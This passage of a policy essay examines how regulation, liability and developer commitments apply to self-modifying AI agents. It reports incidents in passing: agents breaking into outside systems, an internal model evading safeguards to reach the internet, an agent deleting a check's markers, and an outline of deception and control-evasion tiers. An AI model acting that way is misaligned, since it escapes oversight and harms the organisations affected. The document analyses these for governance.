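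In an FDA example, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen show that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer retrains the software under an authorised plan and discovers that the new version can also predict instability before it starts. Doctors might value this more than the intended improvement. But the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can offer the feature.

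In that example, people noticed the new ability and could wait for approval before offering it. A self-modifying agent may use a new ability immediately. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers could not have listed the features its agents would add to their own code. A developer could write a broader plan that allowed any code change as long as the result passed 10,000 tests. The FDA recommends that plans contain a limited number of specific changes, so it would probably not accept such a plan for a medical device. This caution is sensible because tests protect only the abilities that someone thought to measure. When AFlow changed an agent's workflow to solve more coding problems, the agent also became much more likely to write malicious software when asked.

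The AI Act creates a similar difficulty. An unplanned change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a high-risk agent edited its own code every night, the provider would have to check each time whether either had happened.

The FDA's rules and the AI Act also depend on a person having decided what the system is for. Planned changes to a medical device must keep it within its intended use, and the FDA defines AI as working towards "human-defined objectives". In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that a plan might let software for spotting early signs of a disease become an aid to definitive diagnosis. The agency is now more cautious and considers most changes to the conditions and patients a device is stated to be for too hard to judge in advance. The AI Act's definition of AI allows for objectives that nobody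 has stated, but under the Act a high-risk system is still assessed against the purpose its provider gives.

An agent that only chooses subgoals can meet this requirement. The purchasing agent's purpose is to keep the office stocked, and a reviewer can ask whether opening a credit account serves that purpose. An agent that chooses its own task has no purpose to review it against, so nobody can say which cases belong in its test set or whether a change has taken it outside its intended use. A provider could declare that the purpose is "any useful task", but then hardly any change would fall outside it, and no test set could represent everything the agent might do.

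### Liability without prediction

Lawmakers could argue that they do not need to know what a product will do as long as someone pays when it hurts people. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly takes this approach. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

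Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers will therefore struggle to defend themselves by arguing that the system learned the behaviour on its own.

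Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence for defects that come from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. According to the preamble, if continuous learning changes a product substantially, the law should treat the product as newly marketed on the date of the change. This restarts the manufacturer's liability period, which is normally ten years.

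After an accident, courts still have to decide how safe people could have expected a learning product to be, and therefore what behaviour was acceptable. Manufacturers also still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect using the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control, although member states can restrict this defence.

Under the directive, people can claim only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. If the purchasing agent signs up the company that owns it for useless subscriptions, the company has lost only money, so it must rely on its contract with the seller.

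Liability can work well when failures are rare and independent of one another. Suppose a firm sells 10,000 household robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an injury that costs €50,000. The firm can expect about one injury a year and can cover the cost by charging an extra €5 a year per robot, without knowing which one will fail or why.

Now suppose the robots learn from a shared memory, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a false lesson makes every robot cause such an injury. The expected cost is still €5 per robot, but if it happened, the claims would total €500 million. A firm with €20 million could pay only 4% of that, even though the claims were legally valid. The injured people would have been better off if someone had tested the lesson before it reached every robot.

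## What AI developers have promised, and whether they kept it

AI developers also make promises in safety frameworks, voluntary agreements, sales contracts and essays by their chief executives. A seller of the purchasing agent could make promises about the agent's behaviour (it never overspends), its permissions (it never holds the password to the company's bank account), the seller's procedures (engineers test every update before release) or compensation (the seller refunds whatever the agent wastes). Most of what the leading developers promised in 2026 concerns their procedures, which they control much better than they control their models.

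### The White House accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Under one clause, which comes close to a promise about behaviour, each company will "implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models and make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (text in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

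This may be a promise of result, which a single break-in would violate, or only a promise of best efforts. The UNIDROIT test, which considers the risk normally involved, favours the second reading, because agents from two of the signatories had broken into outside systems that same summer. The phrase "in unintended ways" is also too vague to set a bound. After its own tests went wrong, the UK AI Security Institute had to decide which of the agents' actions it had not intended.

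The accord's other commitments are easier to check. Each company will have an internal team that tests the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from both. Anyone with access to the company can find out whether the committee exists. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

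The companies have a mixed record on the earlier voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on those commitments. OpenAI did best, with 83% of the available points, while the average was only a little over half. Most of the companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights from theft. The scores are based on what companies had made public, so an outsider deciding whether to rely on the promise can't tell whether a company that scored zero failed to protect its weights or protected them well without saying so.

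### What OpenAI's framework commits it to

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more detailed, partly because the company wrote it to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers severe risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident. One risk category is loss of control, which includes cases where a developer cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down its model.

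OpenAI's firmest commitment concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after a developer has taken precautions. If this exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that reduce it sufficiently. OpenAI can promise this without predicting anything about the model, because it decides what it releases. But it also decides what level of risk is acceptable, and describes its decision on whether a model has reached a danger threshold as "a holistic judgment". To prove a breach, an outsider would have to show that OpenAI released a model after judging its risk unacceptable, and evidence that the model was dangerous would not establish that.

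The framework sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers by what a model can do:

| Tier | What the model can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Underperforms on a test when instructed to |
| 2 | Matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection | Inserts hidden flaws in software that survive expert review |
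| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control | Gains resources despite active countermeasures |

A commitment tied to tier 3 has a weakness, since a model belongs there when monitoring can no longer reliably show what it is doing. OpenAI partly deals with this by sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. It also says these tiers, apart from the risks of self-improvement, "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially".

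The framework takes some account of change after release. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a minimum for a model's abilities, because better surrounding software may draw out more. It also promises to update its report on a model covered by EU law if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed the model's abilities. This approach suits a developer that releases a series of tested versions. OpenAI's examples of reasons to update the report do not include an agent's saved notes, although it could treat them as a change in how customers use the model.

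Outside scrutiny is mostly optional. OpenAI "may solicit" input from external experts, including independent evaluators, so it would break no promise by asking nobody.

Under California's law, a large developer that does not follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's framework has the same 30-day rule, counted from the update, so the public might learn of a weaker rule a month after it took effect. When it announced the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that it expected its approach to keep evolving.

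### Who pays when the agent fails

A customer whose agent wastes money may care more about getting it back than about the developer's procedures. Business software contracts commonly supply the product "as is", with no warranty that it will work without error, and cap the seller's liability at the fees for a recent period, often a year. If the purchasing agent costs $30 a month, a one-year cap would be $360. The agent could waste $6,000 in that year without exceeding its monthly spending limit.

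AI developers do promise compensation for some losses. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over what their models produce. A developer can estimate the cost of this promise from lawsuits and licence fees. The cost of covering every bad order would be much harder to estimate, because it would depend on each customer's instructions and on websites the developer has never seen.

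Insurers have begun to cover a few promises about AI performance. Munich Re has insured sellers' guarantees about their AI products since 2018, and pays if a product falls below the stated standard. Armilla, a Canadian firm, began selling similar cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. In an example from the launch, the policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. This suits systems that learn, because payment depends on a measured decline, even if nobody foresaw its cause. It does require results that can be counted as right or wrong. Checking 200 answers is enough to tell 85% accuracy from 95%, but for a system that makes purchases, people would first have to agree on what counts as a correct purchase.

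Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A company that buys an agent may therefore find that neither its supplier nor its existing insurer will pay for harm the agent causes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to stay liable even when they have complied with AI regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that they should be responsible for harms they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care". Under this rule, a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing if its model still caused harm, whereas the EU's new product liability rules can make it pay.

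### How a safety case works

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before AI passes each of a series of capability thresholds. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, which consists of a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

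Suppose the seller claims that the purchasing agent cannot cost its owner more than $500 a month. The argument might be that all spending goes through one payment card, that the card issuer declines anything above the limit, and that the agent has no other way to commit money. The evidence would include the issuer's settings, a test in which 200 attempts to overspend all fail, and a list of the accounts the agent can use. Now suppose the agent opens a credit account with a paper supplier. The card's settings and the test results are still correct, but the claim is false because the agent now has another way to commit money. A reviewer who had the test results but not the argument might not notice.

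In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that researchers writing safety cases for advanced AI have adopted the term but left out much of the method. One published design supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack with evidence alone, and doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. A seller would make the same mistake by citing "3,000 clean tasks" as evidence that an agent "never accepts a bad subscription" without explaining why the banners in the test resemble those the agent will meet.

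Their main objection is that safety cases for advanced AI start too late. Engineers in safety-critical industries start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system goes out of use. AI developers usually start one once the model exists, and argue that the model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, with testing as only one step. They warn of "paper safety", where a document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

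The Hugging Face break-in supports the argument for beginning a safety case before training. OpenAI found afterwards that training had rewarded some of the agents' attempts to probe the systems around them. Anyone preparing a safety case before training would have had to consider what the training might reward, while there was still time to change it.

The comparison with engines has limits, because an engineer can often calculate how a thicker blade will affect an engine's strength, but nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's honesty. A developer could carefully record every decision and still not know whether the decisions worked. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt also worries that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a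 proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

A system that keeps changing needs a safety case that changes with it. OpenAI's framework partly meets this need, because the company promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. For the purchasing agent, one such condition would be "the agent can buy on credit". If an agent rewrites its own code every night, its developer won't revise the whole safety case every day, and would have to base it on parts that the agent cannot change.

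### Two companies that slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on new models in the autumn of 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Altman and Brockman say the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

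A company's willingness to lose money is better evidence of its intentions than a statement of principle. But outsiders cannot tell from one pause what would trigger another, or what OpenAI had to achieve before it resumed. By early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so any gap in new releases had been short.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more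 than a few months apart.

The delay applies only to this stage of training. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits they will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

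Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that outsiders cannot check any of this, because they never saw the original November schedule and will not see training start. The post also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said there that it had chosen to delay a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft.

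That filing makes the announcement less newsworthy but more credible, because a company that misleads investors in such a document risks legal action. The blog's author therefore accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. But the filing doesn't help anyone assess whether the company will be ready in January, and Anthropic is the only judge of that.

It is hard to tell from Anthropic's share price what the delay cost. The shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the newly listed shares that day, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, so the rise may have had little to do with Amodei's essay.

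### When a company's AI builds its successor

When a developer uses its newest model to build the next one, self-modification happens at the level of the whole company. The model can write training code, design experiments or grade practice answers, and people then use the results to build its successor, all without the model editing its own weights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if AI systems become able to build their successors entirely, the ways people secure, monitor and shape them will matter much more. Any flaw that a model passes on could reach every later version.

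This process already seems to be speeding up development. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believe much of the increase comes from AI's help, according to the Associated Press story. Well-specified tasks are the easiest to measure, so the estimate may not apply to research that requires judgment about what to try.

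Some of this research needs little supervision. Business Standard reports that Claude Mythos 5 designed circuits for quantum computers by proposing a design, receiving a score from an automatic evaluator and trying again, without human input between rounds. People had chosen the task and the evaluator. If a model designed training methods this way, the evaluator would be an important safeguard, but it could fail in the same way as the check that a Darwin Gödel Machine agent defeated by deleting the check's markers.

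Anthropic has responded with an experimental rule. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Unlike most of the promises in this section, the rule limits what a model is permitted to work on.

The rule's only bound is the number of days, which anyone with the right records could check. It is much harder to say which models advance the frontier, or whether a project aims to improve capabilities. For example, a method that makes training more stable could help researchers both study a model's honesty and build a stronger model. Tech Trenches compares the rule to a file of instructions that an agent is free to ignore, because Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. The comparison would be weaker if Anthropic used software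 to block the model's access to capabilities research and let an outside evaluator read the access logs.

The waiting period delays research only a little when a new model is slightly better than the old one. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a two-week wait sets research back by about 2.3 days. If it would double the speed, the same wait sets research back by seven days. The rule therefore slows development most when a new model would speed up research the most, which is also when a mistake would spread fastest.

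Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the overall effect using a model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, waiting 14 days after each new system delays superintelligence by 37 days, and waiting 60 days delays it by 126. By comparison, Amodei had written in September of buying "an extra year or two". The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous system during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. The figures come from a speculative simulation, but this explanation is convincing without it.

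A wait can also give people time to find problems before a model influences its successor. Two weeks is short for this, since Anthropic took months to discover that its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Deliberate tests on a new model may find problems sooner than a review of old records did. But accounts of the rule describe only a delay, with no test that the model must pass at the end of it. The rule would need such a test to block unsafe models. Business Standard notes that there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor.

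### A limit on intelligence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and limits on the pace of progress more generally. The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that a system vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. On X, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

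To measure intelligence, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which Scrivens used to judge versions of GPT-2, alongside other tests. The formula is

*perplexity = exp(−average of log p)*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its own models over time, despite the commercial sensitivity, to help establish a shared measure.

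Perplexity has an advantage over "superintelligence" as the basis for a limit, because a regulator could set a number and check whether a model had crossed it. Companies would have to test on the same text, kept out of their training data, and correct for differences in how their models divide text into tokens.

A limit on a model's perplexity does not limit what an agent built around it can do. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on software problems by rewriting the code around a frozen model, while the model's perplexity on any fixed text would have stayed the same. This kind of limit is therefore weakest against self-modification that leaves the weights alone, and it does not restrict which goals an agent chooses.

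OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This addresses the danger more directly, but OpenAI does not specify in its essay how monitorable a model must be for development to continue.

### Objections from opposite sides

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks AI companies are asking for too much regulation. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said product liability should discipline them instead of an approval system. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he attributed the calls for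 a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

After Amodei's November essay, Sacks accused Anthropic of using regulation to suppress competitors. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to cover any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The newspaper puts the largest current models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks argues that all the rules would then apply to a start-up that fine-tuned an openly available model trained with only 10²⁵.

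The low threshold would burden small firms, but it could also have a safety purpose. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with only ten training examples, so even a small company can make a model more dangerous. Lighter duties for firms that only fine-tune models might address both concerns. Amodei and Sacks both want to keep liability, and disagree mainly about whether it is enough. Liability compensates people after a harm, and a company that has lost control of a powerful model may be unable to pay.

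Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary and would pause AI research as soon as possible to help secure one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

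*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. It notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slower progress. A company in that position could be sincere and still benefit from rules that preserve the current ranking of companies. Its motives don't determine whether the rules are good, but they are a reason to have someone else set the thresholds.

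### Promises that their makers can rewrite

| Source | Operative words | What the promise is about | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | "implement robust internal controls" | Procedures | An audit that finds no working controls |
| OpenAI's framework | "is not deployed unless" | Procedures | A release after OpenAI had judged the risk unacceptable |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Wait 14 days | The model's permissions | Records of the new model doing capabilities research on day 10 |
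| Amodei's essay | "we would stop" | The company's future conduct | Proof that Anthropic no longer thought safe AI possible and carried on |
| Altman and Brockman's essay | "would rather never build" | The company's priorities | Proof that OpenAI had knowingly given up human control |

The commitments in the two essays are the most dramatic and the hardest to break. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But the people who would have to reach that conclusion are the same people who would have to give up the business, and they could sincerely never reach it. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but a company can share that preference and still disagree with its critics about whether a particular model threatens that control.

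Even a clear promise is worth less if outsiders depend on the company to report whether it kept it. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei concedes in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He gives this as a reason to let outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this in September and says the work has begun. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has also agreed to some form of it. Evaluators could check the records behind the 14-day rule, but they could not stop Anthropic from shortening the wait to seven days.

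Companies have good reasons to revise their promises. A safety rule from 2023 might require tests that every current model passes easily, or might not cover agents. If nobody could change the rule, it would soon stop protecting anyone, and a company that expected to be bound by it permanently would probably promise less. Revisions can also make a promise stronger. According to Tech Trenches, an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, whereas the delay and the 14-day wait apply regardless of what rivals do.

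The reasons for weakening a promise tend to appear just when the promise starts to matter. A rule against releasing risky models doesn't constrain a company until it has a risky model that it wants to release. At that point a competitor may be weeks behind, and the executives who made the rule can change it. Both companies say they want common standards partly because slowing down alone puts them at a disadvantage. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to "formalize" its voluntary steps over time, acknowledging that they are not yet formal.

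A promise that a developer can rewrite still has some value if the developer must follow the current version and publish any change. California law forbids OpenAI from publishing one framework and following another. A customer can therefore treat the framework as a description of what OpenAI does now, since OpenAI faces a penalty if the description is false. The framework is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI will do next year, when its models may be able to do more of the work of building their successors.

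Medical device makers work under stricter rules than OpenAI. A manufacturer with an authorised change plan can propose looser tests for its software, but must keep using the old ones until the FDA agrees. OpenAI's own staff can approve a change to its framework, and its legal team decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go "for oversight" to two bodies within the organisation that made the promise, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of its Irish subsidiary.
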